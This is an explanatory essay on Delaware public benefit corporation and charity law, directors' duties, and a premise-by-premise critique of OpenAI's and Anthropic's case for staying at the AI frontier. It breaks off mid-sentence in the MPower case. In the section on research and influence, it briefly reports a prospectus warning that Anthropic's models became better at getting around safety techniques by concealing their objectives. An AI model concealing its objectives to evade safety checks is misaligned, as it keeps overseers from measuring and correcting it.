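# Public benefit corporation duties and charitable duties at AI labs: how each treats the case for staying at the frontier

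## Directors' duties in companies, public benefit corporations and charities

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, are two of the leading AI developers, and each has a legal purpose other than making money. OpenAI's purpose, which it calls its mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Both also run very large businesses, with investors who expect a return. Both have justified these businesses with essentially the same claim, the frontier argument: a safety-minded lab serves its mission by building and selling AI as capable as any rival's.

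Even if that claim is true, a lab's directors may act on it only as far as their legal duties allow, and those duties depend on the kind of corporation they direct. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside profit. A charitable nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must carry out its charitable purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI is a PBC controlled by a charity. Both are incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies, so Delaware law sets most of the rules.

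### What a board does

A corporation can own property and sign contracts in its own name, but people have to decide what it will do. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute (*Board of directors*) gives that job to a board of directors, except where the statute or the corporation's founding document provides otherwise. In practice, directors set long-term plans and strategy, hire and fire the chief executive and other senior officers, and oversee those officers, but they do not run the company day to day. A few major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

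The founding document is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which the founders file with the state to create the corporation. It states the corporation's purpose and sets out the classes of stock and their voting rights. Most companies' charters permit any lawful business, but the charter of a PBC or a charity has to state a more specific purpose, and the wording has legal weight. According to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language account on the state's Delaware Corporate Law website, a director's loyalty begins with making sure the corporation acts consistently with its charter. So when a charter mentions the benefit of humanity, the directors have to take that phrase into account, however vague it may be.

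### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors are fiduciaries, meaning they look after something on another's behalf and must put the other's interests ahead of their own. Lori Will, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, summarized their duties as "Be faithful. Be informed" in *Back to Basics*, a speech to corporate lawyers and scholars (Will, 2026).

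The duty of care requires directors to review the information material to a decision and to read it critically instead of taking management's word for it. Courts judge the directors' process rather than the result, and consider how long they had, what they read and whether they took expert advice. A director breaches the duty only by gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful person in the same position would do. A Delaware charter may also exempt directors from paying damages for breaching this duty.

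No charter may do the same for the duty of loyalty. This duty forbids directors to use their position for their own benefit, for example by steering the company into an unfair deal in which they have a stake, or by taking unreasonable steps to keep their seats. Directors must also act in good faith to advance the corporation's best interests, and they may not have it break the law to make a profit.

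The business judgment rule determines how closely courts review directors' decisions. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest and made the decision with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turned out badly. Will's justification is that every significant business decision is a bet, and directors would stop making bets if they were sued over each one they lost.

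The protection is weaker when a majority of the board has a conflict, because the directors must then generally show that a self-dealing transaction was entirely fair to the corporation.

The business judgment rule matters to the frontier argument because that argument rests on guesses about how fast rivals will move, whether safety research needs the newest models, and what would happen if one careful lab dropped out. Judges are poorly placed to check these guesses, and the rule mostly keeps them from trying. But the rule only covers how much a court should defer to directors, not what goals the directors should have pursued, and those goals differ between ordinary companies, public benefit corporations and charities.

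### Three forms of corporation

The directors of a conventional Delaware corporation work for the stockholders. They may treat employees well or spend money on the local community, but according to Will, such interests "can be a means, but not an end." She cites *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), in which the Court of Chancery held that such considerations must eventually lead to value for stockholders. Will argues that this limit keeps directors accountable. Without it, they could defend a choice that hurt stockholders by pointing to the environment, and one that hurt employees by pointing to customers, and would ultimately answer to nobody.

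*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's public account of its governance, argues by contrast that a board with duties only to stockholders will serve the public badly. Anthropic reasons that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. The public therefore bears whatever costs spill over (externalities), such as pollution from factories and financial risk from banks. Anthropic expects the spillovers from AI, good and bad, to be larger than any before.

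Will's position is closer to Anthropic's than it looks, because she does not claim that spillovers are harmless. She leaves them to environmental, labor and consumer law, which limit how a company may pursue profit. Anthropic in effect replies that those limits are incomplete for AI, because the technology is moving faster than the laws and norms that restrain other dangerous industries. If that is right, directors' internal duties must provide some of the restraint that regulators provide in most industries.

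Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation governed by ordinary corporate law except where the PBC provisions differ. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders as such. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Directors may therefore pursue both the public benefit and the stockholders' financial interests for their own sake.

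A charity drops the stockholders altogether. It can charge for what it does and end the year with a surplus, but no owner is waiting for the money. State officials describe the board's task in much the same terms across the country: a guide for board members from the Maine Attorney General makes it their job to see that the organization is "faithfully fulfilling its charitable purpose." Care and loyalty apply to them as well. (Some authorities add a separate duty of obedience to the purpose, and others treat it as a part of loyalty.)

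A charity has no stockholders, so the attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer, is mainly responsible for holding its directors to account. According to a guide from the Ohio Attorney General, protecting a charity's beneficiaries is one of the office's oldest duties and is based on centuries of common law. Donors and beneficiaries generally cannot sue to make a charity spend its money as they expected.

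| | Conventional corporation | Public benefit corporation | Charitable nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the directors serve | The corporation and its stockholders | A balance of stockholders' money interests, people materially affected, and the public benefit in the charter | The charitable purpose in the governing documents |
| Who elects them | Stockholders | Stockholders; the charter can give one class of stock the power to choose some or all directors | Usually the directors already in office |
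| Who may receive profits | Stockholders | Stockholders | No private owner; any surplus stays with the purpose |
| Who can sue to enforce the duty | Stockholders | For the balancing duty, stockholders who together own 2% of the shares, or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | Mainly the state attorney general |

Suppose a board wants to sell a medicine below cost in poor countries. The directors of a conventional drug company would need to explain how this would pay, perhaps through reputation or future customers. The directors of a PBC whose charter named global health could count the patients' recovery as a good in itself and weigh it against the lost revenue. The directors of a charity for treating that disease would need little justification for the low price, and more for raising it.

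As the first and last rows of the table show, a PBC's directors must weigh the interests of outsiders, but those outsiders have no right to sue if the directors weigh them badly. Only stockholders can sue, and they have the least financial reason to object when directors put profit ahead of those interests.

### The two labs

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its original charter, quoted in Latsonas's *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026), stated that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated its property to research on safe AI. Donations didn't cover the cost of the work, and in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled and that capped investors' returns. By 2024 OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general,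 Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits pressure from her and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, with changing the plan. Since 28 October 2025 the business has been a PBC, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time, and on safety and security issues those directors must consider only the mission. But the Foundation is a minority owner. When the deal closed, it held 26% of the PBC's equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

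Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021 and has never been a charity. Choosing that form was its first step in committing itself to a public purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were its outside lawyers for the next step, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) of 2023. Anthropic was concerned that PBC status allowed its directors to consider the public but gave nobody except stockholders any power over them. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it owns a special class of stock that lets it elect one of five directors at first and a majority later. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an offering at $83 a share that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering gave public investors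 little say in the company. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, the trust chooses a majority of the board and a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Outside investors could buy only one of the five classes of stock described in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

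### Trade-off, means or excuse

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a public purpose in their charters and large amounts of outside money, and both hold that the money helps the purpose. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. Morley and colleagues reported a stronger version of the founders' view, that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and sales. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, its board chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the deal would let the organization "keep pushing the frontier of AI," and tied the Foundation's future resources to the company's success.

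OpenAI's leaders had not always talked this way. In a 2017 interview that Latsonas quotes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the nonprofit that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Latsonas compares the change to that of a friend who lectures everyone about veganism for years and then orders a steak. OpenAI's leaders may have had a good reason to change their minds, since frontier AI did turn out to cost billions of dollars, but leaders who had simply come to favor shareholders' interests would give the same reason.

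In its 2023 account, Anthropic says safety and sales align in most day-to-day decisions, and it has never claimed that they always do. The account makes the trust responsible for watching for exceptions, such as when the company might put being first to market ahead of checking a model for catastrophic risks.

When a board says it must sell frontier AI to fulfill a safety purpose, a court or attorney general might interpret the statement in at least three ways. It might describe a trade-off, in which the directors accept some added danger in exchange for revenue or influence. The question is then whether they were entitled to weigh one against the other, and how carefully they did so. The sales might instead be a means to the purpose, as when a charity hospital bills patients to keep its wards open. In that case the directors are not weighing profit against the purpose, and the question is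 whether the sales really make AI safer. Or the stated purpose might be an excuse, and the inquiry would focus on the directors and what they stood to gain. For ordinary companies, Will described the test for this as whether the board acted in good faith or used its stated reason as "a cloak for self-interest."

The same product launch and press release can fit any of these descriptions. Which one applies in law depends on what the directors' duty lets them treat as an end in itself, and on who has standing to make them justify their decision.

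## The argument for staying at the frontier, premise by premise

Whether a lab's sales count as a trade-off, a means or an excuse depends partly on how good the case for making them is. Written out step by step, the frontier argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this lab takes part.
2. Safety research, and influence over rival labs, require models at or near the frontier.
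3. Such models take vast amounts of capital.
4. Raising that capital takes commercial products.
5. This lab is more careful than whoever would take its place.

The labs rarely state all five premises together. Anthropic's most compact version describes the company as making "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted this version to mock it. It covers the first and last premises and part of the second, but leaves out money, which OpenAI has said much more about.

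### OpenAI's version

The second premise appears in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which is a statement of principles, not its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start assisting it. The promise makes sense if leadership is only a means, since a lab that wanted the lead for its own sake would have no reason to give it up.

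Premises three and four came later. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) recalled that its founders had started with no products and had expected progress to come more from researchers' ideas than from supercomputers. By 2019, OpenAI thought AGI would cost about $10 billion. By the end of 2024, it was citing the hundreds of billions that large companies were investing as a sign of what the mission would require. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, connected this need for money to the fifth premise by arguing that without more capital, OpenAI would fall behind richer companies "with no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI."

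In *Our principles*, OpenAI's most recent statement of principles, Altman (2026) does not repeat the sentence about the cutting edge or the promise to stop competing. He explains OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power ("compute") by a belief in "universal prosperity," which requires cheap AI for everyone, and writes that no lab can ensure a good future alone. This is no longer quite the frontier argument, because if giving people AI is itself the benefit, selling it is part of the mission and is justified even if it doesn't pay for safety research.

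### Anthropic's move from following to leading

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its main early statement, gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence. But the company also worried that its research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Several people who talked with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in its early years, reportedly including the investor Dustin Moskovitz, came away thinking that it had a plan to avoid this. As they understood it, Anthropic would train frontier models to study them but release only second-best ones, so it would never push its rivals to go faster.

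Anthropic does not seem to have published any such commitment, although its early conduct was consistent with one. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. Anthropic wrote that it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports Amodei's later account that the company held back because it feared starting an arms race, and that the decision was "very commercially expensive."

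In March 2024, Anthropic presented its new model, Claude 3 Opus, as better than its peers on most of the common tests. People who had believed that Anthropic planned to stay second-best felt misled. Others thought that plan had never been plausible, since few investors would pay for a deliberately inferior product.

Anthropic now justifies staying at the frontier as part of a "race to the top." Amodei (2026) describes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A careful and successful lab publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and it attracts staff and customers whom its rivals then try to win back by being careful too. He says this works better for the company in the lead. Leading therefore became useful to Anthropic's purpose, though the company had once treated it as a danger to be managed.

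The October 2026 prospectus goes further, at least as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company can change its strategy in good faith, and the 2022 decision shows that Anthropic's reasoning did not always favor revenue, but the current strategy gives it no reason to stay behind its rivals.

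### Would somebody else build it?

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable." In November he argued that stopping or pausing development was infeasible, and also undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. The spending figures in OpenAI's 2025 letter are better evidence than either statement. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and Elon Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI. These companies would very likely have continued if OpenAI or Anthropic had closed.

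Dave Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, rejects the premise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes what companies find it profitable to build. The labs have also helped make the premise true. OpenAI said in its 2024 post that its own progress had produced some of the "vibrant competition" in the field. A director deciding in 2026 can fairly take the rivals as given. There were fewer of them in 2019, although OpenAI's lawyers say that for-profit companies were already investing billions in AGI research.

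The first premise also needs to be that somebody else would build powerful AI about as fast, which is harder to show than that somebody would build it eventually. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well. If he is right, a lab that brings powerful AI forward by a year does real damage even if a rival would have built the same thing later. The pace may also be negotiable. Karpf notes that both Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, though a favorable response is easy to give.

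### Research and influence

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on large models:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.
- Researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it.

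Anthropic added in a footnote that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly claims that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

These are the labs' descriptions of their own work, but the basic point is plausible. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment (getting AI to reliably do what its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls models from 2026 a "gold mine of insight."

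However, the comparison shows only that researchers need capable models, while the labs need to show that the researchers' employer must be ahead of its competitors. If every lab slowed down together, researchers could still study the best model in the world. The four reasons also don't require anyone to sell the model. In 2022, Anthropic did research on a version of Claude that the public could not buy.

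Working at the frontier has not solved the alignment problem so far either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so some gloom is normal. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had no such motive when he replied in public that Coxon, an employee who had resigned in September 2026, was correct. According to The State of AI, a news site, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10%, and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far beyond human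 ability). This could be a reason to do more research at the frontier, but it is also a reason to doubt that the research will be ready in time.

Influence, the other half of the premise, depends on rank in a way that research does not. Amodei's best evidence concerns hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. The mechanism is believable, but Amodei is the only source for it, the account makes his own company look good, and he names no practice that spread this way.

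OpenAI also claimed in 2024 that its pursuit of leadership "can inspire other organizations to advance the mission too." As evidence, it cited safety research at other organizations and commercial products similar to ChatGPT. A critic could cite the same products to argue that OpenAI started a race.

### Capital and products

The third premise is the best documented. OpenAI collected $137 million in cash donations in its early years. According to the letter to California, its 2020 model, GPT-3, needed more than 17,000 times the compute of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's count, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, more than a thousand times what OpenAI collected in early donations.

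These sums reflect more than the price of studying frontier models. Some of the compute presumably goes to serving customers, which a lab without products wouldn't need. The best-funded lab also sets the frontier, so each lab's spending raises the price for the others. In 2023 Anthropic could still observe that training a leading model cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider.

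Governments paid for both, which suggests one alternative to the fourth premise. OpenAI's account of its history mentions only donors and investors, and investors wanted to see sales. By 2020, OpenAI wrote, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived, "so we built our first product." It says it also learned from the product how much real-world safety differed from what it had expected in the lab. This is a separate and fairly good argument for releasing models, but it would justify a cautious release to a limited number of users just as well as it would justify a business with hundreds of millions of them.

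Investors also attach conditions to their capital. In the 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers explained that many potential investors had declined to invest because they could not get conventional shares, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changes to the structure. The need for capital thus became a reason to change the rules that were meant to constrain investors.

Critics focused on this step. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the business free to turn into a "normal company," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In *An Open Letter* to the regulators overseeing OpenAI, Not For Private Gain asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress in 2023 as important to the mission had become obstacles to it in 2024.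 OpenAI essentially answered that its rivals had more money and simpler shares to offer. That may explain why investors wanted the safeguards removed, but it doesn't show that the mission could do without them.

### More careful than whom?

The fifth premise compares a lab with whichever lab would take its place, and nobody can identify that replacement. If OpenAI had shut down in 2019, its researchers might have gone to Google, founded several smaller companies, or founded Anthropic sooner. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers listed the spending of its rivals xAI, Meta and Google, but they left out Anthropic, which has a safety purpose in its charter and was founded by people who had left OpenAI. OpenAI's version of the premise looks much weaker if its most likely replacement is Anthropic than if it is Meta.

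Anthropic can point to the 2022 decision and to its September 2026 promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or part of its lead many times. But it has also retreated. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, and in February 2026 it replaced that commitment with published goals and grades its own progress toward them, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. A lab that retreats can still be more careful than its rivals, but the premise then means that it is the least bad lab, a standard that gets easier to meet as the industry gets worse.

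### The speed that each lab adds

The conclusion follows from the five premises only if we add a sixth, that the good the lab does for safety outweighs the harm it does by speeding up other labs. Each new entrant gives the others a reason to hurry, and a leading lab gives them a stronger reason than one that is behind.

Anthropic has never denied that its work at the frontier speeds up AI development. It called the problem a "difficult trade-off" in 2023, and in November 2026 Amodei wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks the company's record validates the strategy overall. His test is whether the total risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. That is the right test, but nobody has measured the risk in either case. Karpf also points out that Amodei is warning about the race while running the company that is winning it.

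The conflict has become sharper as AI has taken over more of the work of building AI. *When AI Builds Itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and that a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much per day as in 2024. It recommended that the world keep open the option of slowing or pausing. As *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out, Anthropic had confidentially filed its draft prospectus three days earlier. In September Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors "must be pursued very carefully, if at all," but Anthropic's business depends on pursuing it if Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly.

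Amodei replies that most of the slowing has to happen across the industry, through coordination and law, so that careful developers don't lose their position to careless ones. Anthropic took some first steps on its own in November, but Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from admitting the evaluators, the company would not pace itself alone. Amodei's reply is reasonable for any one lab, but every lab can give it, and if they all do, none of them will slow down until a government makes them.

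### What a court could check

A judge or attorney general testing the argument could check some of its premises against documents. The other premises are predictions, for which the documents would be only indirect evidence.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What an investigator could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else will build it about as fast | Forecast | Rivals' spending and progress, but not what they would have done without this lab |
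| Safety research needs frontier models | Mostly fact | Which studies used the newest models, and whether older or unreleased ones would have served |
| Influence needs a leading position | Part fact, part forecast | Whether rivals copied the lab's practices, and when |
| Frontier models need vast capital | Fact | Training budgets and compute contracts |
| Capital needs products | Mostly fact | Investors' terms, and any other funding that the board considered |
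| This lab is more careful than its replacement | Forecast based on a record | The lab's safety decisions beside those of its rivals |
| The safety gains outweigh the added speed | Forecast | Whether the board ever tried to estimate either |

The facts mostly favor the labs, and the argument depends mostly on forecasts. Under the business judgment rule, this makes the argument hard to challenge in court. An investigator might learn more by asking whether the directors examined the argument at all, and whether they changed course when the facts changed.

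Some of the dispute is about purpose, which budgets and forecasts cannot settle. Anthropic's stated purpose includes developing advanced AI, and the argument is over what the word "responsible" in it permits. OpenAI's mission does not require it to build AGI itself, and OpenAI said in its Charter that it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI therefore needs the frontier argument more than Anthropic does. Without that argument, or Altman's newer claim that wide access is the benefit, the mission gives OpenAI no particular reason to run one of the world's largest AI businesses.

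For both labs, the argument makes revenue a means rather than a goal. One more sale is therefore justified only while the money, or the position it buys, still serves the lab's purpose. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock offering, so it is fair to ask what the next billion is for. Compute commitments of $800 billion are a serious answer only if the compute itself serves safety. Amodei accepts this kind of limit in principle, writing that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop."

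Whether the law would make a board stop is a separate question. If a premise fails, directors who owe their duty only to the purpose have no reason left to sell, but directors who may also consider stockholders' financial interests still have one.

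## What Delaware's balancing duty requires

When a premise of the frontier argument fails, how far a PBC's directors can rely on stockholders' financial interests depends on a few short sections of Delaware's corporation statute. Since July 2026, it has also depended on a court decision about a company that lends to foreign students.

### The benefit in the charter

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, a PBC's charter can name many kinds of specific public benefit, including artistic, religious, medical, scientific and technological ones. The list is open-ended, so almost any decent aim would qualify. The company must also intend to operate in "a responsible and sustainable manner," but the section doesn't define "responsible" or "sustainable."

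The statute doesn't define "specific" either. A practice note from Practical Law (2020), a reference service for lawyers, advises companies to choose something narrower than the statute's general description of a public benefit. A companion Practical Law (2020) guide to charter provisions gives the example of a company that provides nutritious meals to schoolchildren. Its charter should name those meals as the benefit but not how the company currently provides them, so that the company can change its methods without amending the charter.

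Anthropic's charter separates the goal from the method less clearly than the school-meals charter does. A company with the school-meals charter could close its kitchens if it found a better way to feed children. Anthropic's charter, however, defines the benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, so its directors can count building advanced AI as part of the benefit, provided that they build it responsibly. This makes the case for staying at the frontier easier to make at Anthropic, because the directors do not first have to show that building advanced AI is the best way to help humanity.

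### Three interests and no scale

Section 365(a) contains the balancing duty, which covers stockholders' financial interests, the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the charter's public benefit.

For most companies, the people materially affected are a fairly definite group, such as workers, customers and neighbors. For a frontier AI lab they could include nearly everyone, and their interests conflict. A patient may want cheap medical advice from a new model while a hospital fears a cyberattack using the same model, and the directors should consider both. A board may therefore have to balance these people's interests against each other before it can weigh them against the other two interests.

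The statute gives little guidance on how to balance the three interests. It does not rank them, and Practical Law's practice note concludes that the public benefit has no priority over the others. The statute also sets no minimum for the public benefit, such as a share of revenue or a limit on the risk the company may take, and provides no method for weighing the interests.

Suppose a lab could delay a model by three months at a cost of $5 billion, and its experts' estimates of how much this would reduce the chance of a serious accident range from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The directors need a way to compare dollars with a small and disputed probability. They also have to decide how much weight to give future harm, and whether people not yet born are among those "materially affected." Section 365(a) doesn't specify how to do any of this, so two boards could reach opposite decisions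 from the same facts and both comply.

The duty also protects stockholders, which safety advocates tend to forget. A PBC's directors must consider stockholders' financial interests, even if they think the public benefit is far more important. A company that wants its board to ignore those interests on some subject needs a special term saying so, and OpenAI's PBC has one for safety and security issues.

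### The safe harbor and the conflict rules

Section 365(b) begins by ruling out any duty to the outsiders whose interests the directors weigh.

The rest of the section is the safe harbor. If a decision involves the balancing duty, a director has satisfied all fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders when the decision meets three conditions:

- The director was informed.
- The director was disinterested.
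- The decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

Because of the double negative, directors only have to show that some sensible person might agree with them, not that most would. This standard is close to the business judgment rule, except that the safe harbor does not mention good faith. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has nevertheless described what it protects as good-faith balancing.

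"Disinterested" is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in a conventional corporation. This makes sense in a conventional corporation, where a director with a lot of stock has the same financial interest as the stockholders the board works for, but in a PBC that director has a personal stake in only one of the three interests the board must balance. A director whose wealth depends on the share price can therefore vote on whether to delay a profitable model and still count as disinterested.

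Section 365(c) limits the consequences for directors who fail to balance. A charter can excuse directors from paying damages for some breaches, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance counts as neither if the director has no conflict of interest. The same holds under the rules on when a company may cover its directors' legal costs. If a charter keeps this protection and contains the usual clause excusing directors, a director without a conflict who neglects the public benefit will not personally owe damages for it. The protection does not cover every remedy, so a court could in principle still order a board to change course.

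### Reports to stockholders

Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results under those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

The board thus sets the standards and judges whether the company has met them. The statute does not require the company to publish that assessment or have an outsider check it, although a company can require both in its charter or bylaws. The law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) says that many other states are stricter. Their requirements include third-party evaluations, a director or officer responsible for the benefit, and public annual reports.

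A board that believed the frontier argument could sincerely fill in such a report without telling stockholders whether AI had become any safer. It might set an objective of keeping the company's models at the frontier, adopt their rank on common tests as its standard, and report that they came first on most of them. Section 366 leaves the choice of measures to the board, which could instead report how often it delayed a release over a safety concern or how often outside evaluators found something its staff had missed.

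The report is still somewhat useful because directors have to commit in writing to some account of the benefit, which stockholders can later compare with what the company did.

### What changed in 2020

Delaware created PBCs in 2013 through *Senate Bill No. 47*. The text of sections 365(a) and 365(b) has not changed since then, but *House Bill No. 341*, which the governor signed in July 2020, changed the rules around those sections.

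| | Original 2013 statute | Since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholder vote to become a PBC | 90% of each class of stock | A majority |
| Stockholder vote to stop being one | Two-thirds of each class | A majority |
| Can stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC ask a court to set a fair price for their shares? | Yes | No |
| Is a failure to balance, without a conflict of interest, bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of damages? | Possibly, unless the charter ruled it out | No, unless the charter provides otherwise |

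The legislature had reduced the required vote from 90% to two-thirds before 2020. The later amendments also clarified how much stock stockholders must hold to sue over balancing, and clarified that directors' ordinary stock ownership is not a conflict of interest.

These changes made it easier and safer to run a PBC, and presumably helped the form to spread. Veeva Systems, a software company that went public as a conventional corporation in 2013, became a PBC in 2021. But the changes also made the form easier to leave, because doing so now takes a majority of the stock instead of two-thirds of every class, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's PBC adopted the form under the 2020 rules, so any stronger commitment has to come from their own documents.

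### Must a board balance, or may it?

Anthropic has described balancing both as something the law permits and as something it requires. In its 2023 account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" a PBC's directors to balance the three interests. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who worked on the trust, similarly wrote that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue the interests together. But on the cover of the preliminary prospectus for its 2026 stock offering, Anthropic told investors that "we are required to balance" them.

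The statute supports the prospectus. Sections 362 and 365(a) both use "shall," the usual word for a legal obligation. Practical Law's practice note and the first Delaware judge to rule on the duty in a written decision also treat balancing as a requirement.

However, the 2023 wording describes the result accurately. A board must consider all three interests, but it may give them almost any weights. It may accept lower profits for the sake of the public benefit, but it doesn't have to in any particular case. The clearest breach would be to leave out an interest altogether. It would be much harder to show a breach because the board gave an interest too little weight.

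The two documents also had different purposes. In 2023 Anthropic was explaining why it wanted a trust as well as PBC status, and one of its reasons was that PBC status gave directors no incentive to favor the public. In the prospectus, it had to warn people buying shares that the board would not work for them alone. Each choice of word suited its audience, so the change is not good evidence that Anthropic now takes the duty more seriously.

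The obligation makes some difference to the frontier argument because directors must consider whether their frontier models serve the public benefit. They could ignore that question and run an ordinary business if balancing were optional. They can still answer it in any way that satisfies the safe harbor.

### The MPower case

For 13 years, no Delaware court issued a written decision on what these duties meant in practice. The first came on 29 July 2026, when Nathan Cook, a vice chancellor (judge) of the Court of Chancery, decided *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). Cook dismissed the case before either side presented evidence, so he took the facts from the stockholders' complaint and assumed they were true.

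MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. By late 2024, it had made more than $600 million in loans and seemed to be heading for profitability. But its agreements with lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and its attempt to raise money by selling stock had failed.

Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered MPower financing on 20 January, initially proposing $15 million. They already owned 25.5% of MPower's common stock, and MPower owed them nearly $109 million. On 30 January, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company and reduce everyone else's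 stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

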